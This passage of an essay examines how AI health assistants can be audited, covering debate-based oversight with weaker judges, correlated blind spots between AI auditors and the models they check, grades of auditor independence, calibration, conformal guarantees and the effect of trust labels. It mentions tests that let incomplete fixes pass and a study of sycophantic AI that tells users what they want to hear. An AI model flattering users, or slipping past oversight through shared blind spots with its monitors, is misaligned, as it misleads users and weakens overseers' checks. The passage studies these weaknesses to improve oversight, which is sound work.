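The approach is less reliable for long answers. If a checker wrongly faults 1% of sound steps, it will fault at least one step in 63% of sound 100-step arguments. Missing a single bad step can be worse, as the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts showed. The checker also misses omissions because it looks only at the claims an answer makes. "Muscle strain often causes chest tightness", "muscle strain is rarely dangerous" and "rest usually helps" could each pass, but the answer would still be bad if it never mentioned heart problems.

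### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only has to recognise a good objection rather than think of one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to questions about a story they could not read. Two debaters who could read the story each argued for one answer, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48% without help. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive without retraining, for example by generating several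 arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This is encouraging because the added persuasiveness could have helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it reliably beat a judge working alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters and the judge had the same material.

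*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied a more everyday problem, judging disputed claims about COVID-19. People heard either one AI adviser or two opposing ones, and those who heard two were about 10 percentage points more accurate. People with mainstream views gained about 15 points and sceptics about 5, so the method helped less when people's own beliefs were further from the evidence.

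A debate judge has the same trouble with rare errors as any other imperfect grader. If the judge is right 88% of the time and a health assistant is wrong 5% of the time, 72% of the answers the judge faults will be fine. The usual correction for this requires questions with known answers, which the auditor lacks here. Debate is probably more useful for choosing which answers a panel of specialists should review.

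The experiments also ensured that one debater defended the truth. But if both systems have learned the same false belief about chest pain in women, neither will raise the objection the judge needs. A debater may also make a long argument whose flaw neither side can find, and the judge then cannot tell it from a sound one.

### AI auditors and shared mistakes

Most of these methods need far more checking than people can do, so auditors use AI systems. OpenAI used AI agents in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, as did the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The agents in OpenAI's audit did well. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and the agents found 200 of them broken, with a researcher making the final decision. Five engineers reviewed each task and put the number of broken tasks at 249. Their most common verdict was never "not broken" for any flagged task.

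The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests make AI systems look more capable than they are. The difference may come from how the two groups used the labels, but an auditor should want to know whether AI reviewers tend to overlook the errors that AI systems make.

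If the assistant gives a wrong answer to 5% of questions, and the AI auditor gives a wrong verdict on 5%, independently, both will err on 0.25% of questions. If the auditor is wrong in half the cases where the assistant is, both err on 2.5%, ten times as many. Consider an answer that the auditor has approved. With independent errors, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.3%. With the overlap, it falls only to 2.6%. In general,

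P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The example with the overlap has a correlation of about 0.47.

Measured correlations can be about that large. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, by the same formula that reduces the effective sample size when test questions are variants of one another. At that correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to about 2.3 votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With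 four options, random wrong choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. These figures make independence a bad default assumption, though none of them measures how often an AI auditor misses a medical assistant's mistakes.

People also share mistakes, since some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

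An auditor can plant errors to measure part of the overlap between the mistakes an assistant makes and the mistakes an AI auditor misses. They mix 200 of the assistant's known mistakes with correct answers and count how many of the mistakes the AI auditor approves. The mistakes have to come from the assistant under audit, because an AI auditor may easily catch errors that a person invented. This test only covers mistakes that somebody has already recognised.

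### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol in September 2026 that considers these shared weaknesses when judging an auditor's independence. An audit gets a grade from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, and its overall grade is the lowest of the three. They wrote the protocol for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision, but the grades make sense for a chatbot too.

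| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and auditee share technically | What evidence the audit rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee's operators or the system itself | Same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
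| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that an outsider has witnessed |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component | Records produced in attested hardware, or with a cryptographic proof |

If the company won't reveal which model it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. A named person has to sign the conclusion, even if AI systems did most of the work.

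Suppose an outside firm, paid by the maker of the health assistant, evaluates its answers with the same model that wrote them and takes those answers from the company's logs. The firm gets a grade of 2, the model 0 and the logs 1, so the audit as a whole gets the lowest grade, 0. Using another vendor's model and tools would raise it to 1. To reach 2, the company would also have to commit its records to a log that an outsider witnesses, so that it couldn't rewrite them later.

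Ghanem and Al-Bander compared such arrangements by calculating what share of the faults missed by a purchasing agent a second reviewer would catch and report. An internal team using the agent's own model family and ordinary logs would catch and report 5.9% of the faults it could see in principle (a 9.9% chance of catching a fault times a 60% chance of reporting it), and none of the kinds that leave no trustworthy record. An external firm using the same model family and tamper-evident records would report 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding. An internal team with a different technical basis and attested records would report 51.6%. On these assumptions, changing the model matters more than hiring an outsider.

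However, the 5.9% depends heavily on inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose themselves, and other plausible values would put it anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. They say that nobody should quote such numbers as detection rates for a real system. Their calculation also ignores false alarms, so an auditor who flagged everything would look perfect.

Taking the lowest grade can also mislead. The internal team above has grades of 1, 3 and 3, so it fails the suggested minimum for high-risk systems, which is 2 on every scale. Yet in the calculation it finds more than an audit that just meets that minimum, at 51.6% against 45.8%. Readers are therefore better off with all three grades than with the lowest alone.

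Even good grades don't guarantee that the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded digital fingerprints of web pages. In 74 cases, its software stopped reading at a size limit of about 8 megabytes, so the fingerprint was genuine but might have covered only part of the page. They want every important record to list what it covers and what it leaves out. An attested transcript of a medical chat would have the same defect if it stopped before the woman mentioned her arm.

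The grades also don't account for shared mistakes that have no technical cause. A doctor who rechecks the assistant's answers shares no software with it, so the doctor counts as fully independent on the second scale. But if both learned from the same mistaken guideline, they will still agree on the wrong advice.

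## What a user can infer from a published audit

Even if an auditor has done all of this well and publishes an error rate of 5% for the health assistant's answers about chest symptoms, the reply to the woman with the tight chest could have a 30% chance of being wrong. She might infer from the audit that the chance is only 5%.

### The reference class problem

An error rate is an average over the test questions. Suppose 90% of the questions in this audit were routine and the assistant got 2% of them wrong, while the other 10% were hard and it got 32% wrong. The average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%, or 5%, although neither kind of question has that rate. If the woman's question is hard, her risk of a wrong answer is 32%. She may not know that it is hard, because recognising that also takes medical knowledge. If she thinks there is an even chance that it is hard, she should put her risk at 17%.

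The average also changes with the mix of questions. If 30% of late-night messages are hard, the assistant gets 11% of all late-night messages wrong, even though it is no worse at easy or hard questions than at other times.

Separate error rates for separate groups would help, but her message belongs to many groups. It is a fifteen-word message about chest tightness from a woman of perhaps 55. Each of these groups may have a different error rate, and she cannot determine from the audit which one to use. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century when he observed that every individual thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes.

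A user could look at the error rate for the narrowest group that fits her, but narrow groups contain few test questions. Of 500 questions, perhaps 12 came from women in their fifties with chest tightness. Even if the assistant got all 12 right, the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 22%. An auditor therefore has to pick groups that are large enough to measure and that differ in their error rates. They should also be groups that users can recognise, such as "people with diabetes" rather than "atypical presentations".

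People may also apply an audit result too broadly. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that users who see an AI system as a superior mind are more likely to infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. They report no experiment, but users could plausibly make this mistake when they see a badge that says "audited". If the auditor tested only questions about chest symptoms, the badge is no reason to trust the assistant about a child's fever.

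### Warnings on individual answers

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a specific case. They want AI systems to communicate those limits when a user is deciding whether to rely on an answer. One way is to put a warning on answers most likely to be wrong, such as those where the model gave different replies to the same question.

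If 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and a warning appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, then out of every 1,000 answers, the warning appears on 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. An answer with a warning is therefore wrong 24% of the time (30 of 125), and an answer without one about 2.3% of the time (20 of 875). A user can estimate the risk of error in her own answer better from these rates than from the 5% average.

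But 2.3% and 24% are averages too. If the warning works equally well on both kinds of question, the chance that an answer is wrong is:

| Question | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 2.3% | 24% |
| Routine | 0.9% | 11% |
| Hard | 17% | 74% |

A hard question without a warning is still much riskier than the published average. The real figure may be worse than 17%, because a model can be confidently wrong about the cases it finds hard. Three out of four warnings appear on correct answers, so users may learn to ignore the warnings.

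A warning is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Many chatbots display the notice "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, so the risk that a given answer is wrong stays at 5%.

An auditor can certify how often an assistant's warning appears on wrong answers and on right ones, preferably for each group of questions. The auditor should also continue the conversation, because Karnatak and colleagues say that a system should keep signalling its limits when the user asks for confirmation. If a user types "are you sure?" and the assistant drops its caution, the warning has failed when the user needed it most. Karnatak and colleagues propose no method for scoring this, so an auditor would have to design one.

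### Calibration, abstention and conformal guarantees

An assistant could also state how confident it is in each answer. It is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To check this, an auditor groups graded answers by stated confidence. If the assistant claimed 90% confidence for 400 answers and got 312 of them right, the real figure is 78% and it is overconfident. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

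ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |share right in group b − average stated confidence in group b|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in confidence group b and n is the total.

An assistant that states 95% confidence in every answer and is wrong 5% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence tells a user nothing beyond the published average. On hard questions it is right only 68% of the time and still states 95%. An auditor should therefore also report how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and check calibration within groups of questions.

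Abstention means that the assistant declines to answer when it is unsure. In the example above, it could decline the 125 answers that would have carried a warning. It would then answer 87.5% of questions and get 2.3% of those wrong. An auditor should certify the two numbers together, because an assistant can reduce its errors to zero by answering nothing. Users would also lose 95 correct answers among the 125 withheld. On hard questions, the assistant would decline only 26% and still get 17% of the rest wrong. When it declines a question about chest symptoms, the assistant should also say where to get help, because the woman may stay in bed if it only says "I can't help with that".

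Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. For an assistant that gives a probability to each level of urgency, it works like this:

1. The developer takes 99 questions that the model was not trained on, with reference answers, and records the probability that the model gave to the right level each time.
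2. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, which might be 15%.
3. For each new question, the assistant reports every level to which it gives at least 15%.

To prove this, suppose the new question comes from the same source as the other 99. Its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90. For the woman, the model might give 5% to staying at home, 20% to seeing a doctor within weeks, 45% to seeing one within two days, and 30% to going to the emergency department. The assistant would report the last three options, which is honest but doesn't tell her whether she can go to sleep.

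An auditor can certify that the 99 questions came from real users and that their reference answers are sound. The auditor can then use fresh questions to measure how often the sets contain the right answer and how large the sets are. Size matters because a set that lists all four levels always contains the right answer. After updating the model, the developer has to repeat the first two steps because the probabilities will have changed.

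The guarantee is also only an average. If 90% of questions are routine and 10% are hard, a 90% guarantee holds when the sets contain the right answer for 95% of routine questions and 45% of hard ones (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%). Someone with a hard question would then get a set without the right answer 55% of the time. The developer can repeat the procedure for each group to give each its own guarantee, but this needs enough graded questions in every group. No method can give a useful guarantee for every possible group without further assumptions about the data, so the auditor and the developer still have to decide which groups matter.

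### Labels and trust

Most users will never see the calibration error reported in an audit. If they see any of an audit's results, it will probably be as a score, a graded label like the ones on food, or a seal that a product either has or lacks. Several experiments have tested how such labels affect people's trust in AI.

Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults, a sample representative by age and gender. Each person chose one everyday use of AI, such as route planning, and one with higher stakes, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They rated both again after learning about a certification label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the everyday ones. Because the same people gave both ratings and had just answered questions about the label,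 some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The foundation that owns the label also paid a small part of the study's costs.

The label was the existing Digital Trust Label, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" here includes keeping the service running, and none of the four headings covers how often the AI is right. In 12 interviews that accompanied the survey, some people noticed this gap and feared that, without accuracy figures, the label could lead to "blind trust". One wanted a criterion requiring the AI to have been right 99% of the time rather than 80%. But 71% of survey participants said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had a label.

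Later experiments have mostly found that labels raise trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, the first with 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages. A simple label increased trust and the intention to use an AI system, and a label that listed principles of trustworthy AI worked better than one that didn't. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled systems less, although they had learned nothing bad about those systems.

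In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a green, yellow or red label, supposedly showing how well they met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random, but trust and the intention to use a product still rose from red to yellow to green. Advertising slogans made no difference. Products without a label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow one. If real buyers behave like this, a company that expects a red label is better off staying out of a voluntary labelling scheme.

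Pfeuffer also found that people who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the colours. They may have better understood what the label was supposed to mean, but that did not protect them from a meaningless label.

The main exception is an experiment on automated investment advice. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. One group was told nothing about the quality of their robo-advisor, one was told that a reliable agency had certified it, and one was told that a mathematical proof showed it would take their preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing can't. For instance, it can establish that no risk-averse customer will ever be offered a risky portfolio. Neither the certificate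 nor the proof had much effect on trust, but trust changed substantially when participants later learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

Those reactions are nearly the reverse of what the evidence justifies, because one investment result is weak evidence about an adviser and a proof about all inputs is strong evidence. It is unclear why labels had so little effect here. One possible reason is that people in Tausch's study saw only one version, while Scharowski's participants rated the same system with and without a label, which makes the label stand out. But de Almeida's first experiment also showed each person only one version and did find an effect. The products, the wording of the labels and the samples all differed, so the size of the effect in one study is a poor guide to its size in another.

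Warnings seem to change opinions more than behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that told them what they wanted to hear. Those who saw a warning about this trusted the system slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the warning and the kind of trust. The largest drop would move an average person from the 50th to about the 43rd percentile of trust. The warnings had little effect on how much the system's advice swayed people. A plain notice that they were interacting with an AI had no detectable effect.

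### Better-placed trust

More trust is good for users only if it is better placed, meaning that they rely more on right answers or less on wrong ones. Suppose people act on 70% of an assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, and a seal raises this to 80%. A survey would show an increase in trust, but at an error rate of 5%, people would act on 40 wrong answers for every 1,000 answers given, up from 35.

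A seal could help people choose between products, but it can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the same seal appears beside every answer. A user who switches from an assistant with an error rate of 12% to one with 4% is better off even if she learns nothing about any single answer. I think this is the best argument for seals, but it requires that the better products receive them.

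The experiments by Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer couldn't test this because they used described or invented systems, which have no error rate. They show that a label can persuade people, but whether it also informs them depends on how the certifier awards it.

### The TRUSTe seal

The best-documented case of a seal going to the wrong recipients comes from websites. TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of online privacy practices in the 2000s, and companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones. He measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers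 to look for spyware.

In Edelman's data, 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A seal is informative only if trustworthy and untrustworthy sites receive it at different rates, and a seal of approval should go to trustworthy sites more often. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

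Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the parties most eager to accept an offer are those with something to hide. A well-known shop hardly needs a seal because customers already trust it, so a company that makes its money from spyware has much more to gain from one. If the certifier checked carefully, that company would fail or would not apply, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. From January 2003 it handled 3,416 complaints from users, and by its own account none required a site to change anything. It charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year, so rejecting an applicant meant losing a fee.

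Edelman suggests that sites can keep paying for a worthless seal for years because users learn slowly and still trust it based on the reputation of its early holders. His data fit this explanation. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although he had to judge the earlier sites by their later behaviour. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications.

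TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims can be true without contradicting Edelman, because a seal can improve every site that gets it and still attract sites that were much worse to begin with. A better objection concerns the choice of measure, since SiteAdvisor penalised sites for sending users hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Another possible objection is that certified sites were more complex, so more could go wrong. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

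A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter entry rules. Among other things, applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. The difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance, but there was no clear sign of adverse selection. But the checks were slow, and the programme issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

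An AI seal could have the same problem if the certifier mostly reads documents that the developer supplies. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by independent assessors who collect their own evidence, with serious consequences for failing. They also want the process to be light enough that good companies still apply, but BBBOnLine's backlog suggests that this is hard to combine with thorough checks. Another remedy is to publish results for every product in the market, including those that fail. Companies then cannot opt out of the comparison, and users no longer mistake an unlabelled product for one with a yellow label.

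### Whether an audit makes users check less

An accurate label could still do harm if people stopped checking the answers. The only direct evidence I know of is a study in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. I know of it only second-hand, from a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*. Before using the system, people who heard that it was certified trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). Both effects disappeared after they had used it, when trust and vigilance depended mainly on how well the system worked. When the system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified.

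Those results are only partly reassuring for the woman. The participants could apparently tell how well the system was doing, but she can't, so her first impression may last. OwnYourAI also reports that certification helped people follow correct advice more often when systems were unreliable. Their trust would be better placed only if they didn't also follow incorrect advice more often, and the summary doesn't give that figure.

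The Reddit accounts that Owens and colleagues collected suggest that users may do little checking to begin with. According to a figure cited by Lack and colleagues, less than 1% of people follow the link in Google's AI summaries to compare the summary with its source.

Users can check fewer answers and still be misled less often. If they check one answer in five and catch every error in the answers they check, an assistant with a 5% error rate misleads them 4% of the time. Users who stopped checking after an audit would be better off if the audit had led the developer to cut the error rate to 3%, but worse off if the rate had stayed at 5%. The average can hide the most important change, though, because people probably check the answers they doubt. If the assistant gets 32% of hard questions wrong and users had been checking half of its answers to those questions, a seal that made them stop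 would raise their risk there from 16% to 32%.

### What a published result should state

An audit of a medical assistant usually reports the share of emergencies the assistant missed, but a user who has been told to wait needs to know how often people given that advice turn out to need emergency care. Suppose 2% of messages describe an emergency, and the assistant misses 8% of these and sends 12% of everyone else to hospital. Of 1,000 people, it tells about 864 to wait, and one or two of them need emergency care. That is about 2 in every 1,000 people told to wait, far lower than the 8% miss rate. Among people over 50 who are sweating or breathless, perhaps 20% have an emergency and the assistant misses 20% of those. If it sends the same 12% of the others to hospital, about 54 in every 1,000 people in this group who are told to wait need emergency care.

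With these invented numbers, the notice in the app could read:

> In September 2026, doctors checked this app's answers to messages about chest symptoms from real users. Of every 1,000 people it told to wait, about 2 needed emergency care. Among those over 50 who were also sweating or breathless, about 54 in every 1,000 did. If that describes you, call the emergency number and do not use this app to decide. A nurse helpline that answered the same messages made about half as many of these mistakes. We did not test questions about children or about medicines. This result expires on 31 December, or earlier if the company changes the app. The company paid for the test but did not choose the questions.

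The notice names a group that people can recognise and tells its members what to do. It also compares the app with an alternative. It could link to the full report, which has the margins of error, the grading rules and the results for every group.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a notice like this leads to better decisions than a seal or no notice. An auditor could test this before publishing the notice by showing lay readers a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the notice, and counting how many of each they follow.

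## Whether trust in an auditor can replace checking for oneself

The woman with the tight chest can read a notice in the app about how often its advice is wrong, but she has to take the auditor's word for the numbers. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a person loses by this kind of reliance, mostly in writing about doctors and scientists.

### Relying on other people's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. Collecting the evidence for all his beliefs would take more than a lifetime, but he argues that he can still hold them rationally. If a doctor has good reasons to believe something, and a patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has them, then the patient has good reasons to believe it too, even if she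 couldn't understand the doctor's reasons. If people had to check the evidence themselves to be rational, they would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. Hardwig concludes that a layperson usually shouldn't make up her own mind on a matter for experts, and that even a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't diagnose herself.

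Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. No author could have done the work alone, and many didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He suggests that perhaps only the group knows the result. Similarly, in a good audit, doctors would write the reference answers, engineers would confirm which version of the product they tested, and statisticians would calculate the margin of error, but nobody would check all of it.

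Hardwig also requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. If the woman phones a doctor, the chain ends with a person who has considered her symptoms. The auditor has never read her message and only has evidence about how the assistant answered other people. Hardwig's argument therefore supports believing the published error rate more directly than it supports believing that her own chest pain can wait. To get from the error rate to her own case, she has to solve the reference class problem.

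### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman objects to Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as blind. He asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence the novice could use. A user would face this choice if one assistant told her to wait and another told her to go to hospital.

A novice could compare two experts' arguments. Most of their claims will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only an expert can judge whether they are true. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is a fallible sign of greater expertise. An audit report adds little to this, since its claims about sampling and grading are mostly esoteric too.

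She could also count how many experts agree. Goldman shows that the count can be worthless if the experts copy each other. Suppose two auditors, X and Y, both approve an assistant. The strength of their combined evidence that it is safe is

[P(X approves | safe) / P(X approves | unsafe)] × [P(Y approves | X approves, safe) / P(Y approves | X approves, unsafe)]

If auditors X and Y work independently, and each approves 90% of safe assistants and 30% of unsafe ones, each approval is three times as likely when the assistant is safe. A user who starts with even odds should then be 75% confident that the assistant is safe after one approval and 90% confident after two. If Y copies X, Y's approval adds no evidence, and she should stay at 75%. The same is true if Y endorses 80% of X's approvals whether or not X was right. But Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement between experts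 who aren't independent can still be worth something. For example, if Y chose carefully whom to copy, the copying is some evidence that X is good. A second audit adds much less if it reuses the first one's questions and reference answers.

An audit mainly provides appraisal by other experts. Goldman counts degrees and professional accreditation as this kind of appraisal because they show that established experts have found someone competent. In his terms, an auditor is a meta-expert, an expert who rates other experts.

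Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to learn about than anything else on the list. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap could arise because companies fund research on their more promising drugs. An audit should disclose who paid for it and who chose the questions, but the user still has to decide how much to discount the result.

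Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Ordinary people can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. An error rate is also a track record, but users can't check which of the 500 answers were right, so the auditor has to tell them. The woman therefore has to take the error rate on trust as a meta-expert's appraisal, even though it is track-record evidence for the auditor.

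### The regress objection

If the woman can't judge the answer, she may be no better at judging the auditor. She could ask who accredited the auditor, but then she would need a reason to trust the accreditation body. Hardwig accepts this, and writes that a person who checks one expert through another only extends and refines her reliance on experts.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees with Goldman that the five kinds of evidence are the right ones, but argues that applying them in a hard case takes expertise that novices lack. For example, a well-prepared lobbyist can out-argue a climate scientist. Judging whether scientists agree too readily requires knowing how much they should rely on each other's work, which varies between fields. In practice, people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. Someone who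 starts with good sources will probably find a good auditor, but the same reasoning can lead someone with bad sources to a bad one.

The woman may find it easier to judge an institution's incentives than to judge medicine. She doesn't need to know any cardiology to see that an auditor who loses the contract after a bad report has a reason to be lenient. Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert's word on such grounds, and thinks that bias matters more to them than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly. She can catch crude conflicts of interest this way, but will have more trouble when every candidate has some conflict, because then she has to compare them. An auditor may take no money from a company but depend on it for access, while a university researcher may want a striking result. Levy points out that climate sceptics and climate scientists accuse each other of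 being swayed by money, and that a novice can't easily tell whose incentives bias them more. Good incentives also don't make an auditor competent, since a charity with no stake in the result can still write bad reference answers.

Rival auditors can expose each other's mistakes even if users can't. In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, a second team showed how much a miss rate can depend on the format of the questions. But neither team established how often the product misses emergencies, so a user who wanted a verdict still had to choose between experts. A second audit also happens only if someone pays for it, and rivals may miss the same errors or lack the access they need to find them. Some may have an interest in creating doubt, and Levy notes that people who do this for a living set up their own institutions and award their own prizes.

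Some verdicts can be checked later, as the eclipse prediction can. If an auditor approved five assistants and courts later found that two of them had given dangerous advice, anyone could count that against the auditor. But most audit verdicts are about rates, and no single event shows that an assistant is wrong 5% rather than 10% of the time. Even when something goes wrong, the company can say that the auditor tested an earlier version. Levy adds that where a track record is clear, the dispute has usually ended already, so this evidence is scarcest where people need it most. An oversight body could create a track record by giving auditors systems with known faults and publishing how many each auditor found. The woman would then need to trust the oversight body, but it would have evidence about the auditors that she could never collect herself.

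The regress shows that the woman can't reliably tell a good auditor from a plausible bad one on her own. Her protection has to come mostly from other people who can, and who would say so publicly if the auditor were bad. The regress doesn't show that relying on an auditor is irrational, because checking for oneself also ends in trust. A cardiologist who reads the assistant's reply relies on clinical trials that other people ran.

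### The case that an audit is enough

People already rely on experts' checks instead of their own for much bigger risks. Airline passengers don't read certification reports, and patients take drugs without reading the trials. Hardly anyone thinks they should, and most would make worse decisions if they tried to judge the engineering or pharmacology themselves.

Reliabilism, a family of theories about justified belief, explains why trusting an auditor without checking for oneself can be reasonable. In its simplest version, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show that it does. Levy says that Hardwig and Goldman both accept that people can have knowledge without access to what justifies it. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, also argues that believing on trust can ground both justification and knowledge. If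 the aim is to believe truths and avoid errors, a patient who trusts a reliable auditor is doing well, even if she cannot explain why the auditor is reliable.

Two users can have the same reasons for trusting their auditors even if only one of the auditors is reliable. Visitors who trusted the TRUSTe seal reasoned much like visitors who trusted a better one. On the reliabilist view, only the visitors who relied on the reliable certifier were justified, but neither group could tell whether its certifier was reliable. Reliabilism therefore explains what makes trust in an auditor good, but it doesn't help a user find a good auditor.

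Aviation and medicine also have ways of finding bad verdicts that AI auditing mostly lacks. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own staff. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Passengers could not have known about the fault, but the crashes were obvious, and regulators grounded the plane. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects after approval, although this can be slow. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its American approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

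A health assistant's failures would be much harder to see than plane crashes. Suppose it tells a million people a year to wait, and 2 in every 1,000 of them need emergency care. About 2,000 people a year would be in danger, but they would be scattered across many hospitals that have little reason to record which app a patient used. Pilots also fly on the planes they vouch for, whereas the auditor of a health assistant risks at most its reputation. The comparison with aviation supports trusting an AI audit to the extent that someone would find out if the audit were wrong.

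### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

A user with a good auditor still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that when an AI system is a recognised authority on a subject, its answer should replace the user's own reasons. On the alternative, a total evidence view, she should add the answer to her reasons and weigh them together.

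Preemptionists appeal to track records. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time about whether to go to hospital and the woman's own hunches are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the assistant is right in 93% of cases. Her hunch is therefore too weak to change what she should do, and someone who weighed the evidence correctly would reach the same decision as someone who deferred.

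The two views come apart when she knows something the assistant doesn't. She may not have mentioned that her father died of a heart attack at 48, in which case the assistant answered a question about a slightly different woman. Lange argues that people too readily assume a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account. He would have users withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

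1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
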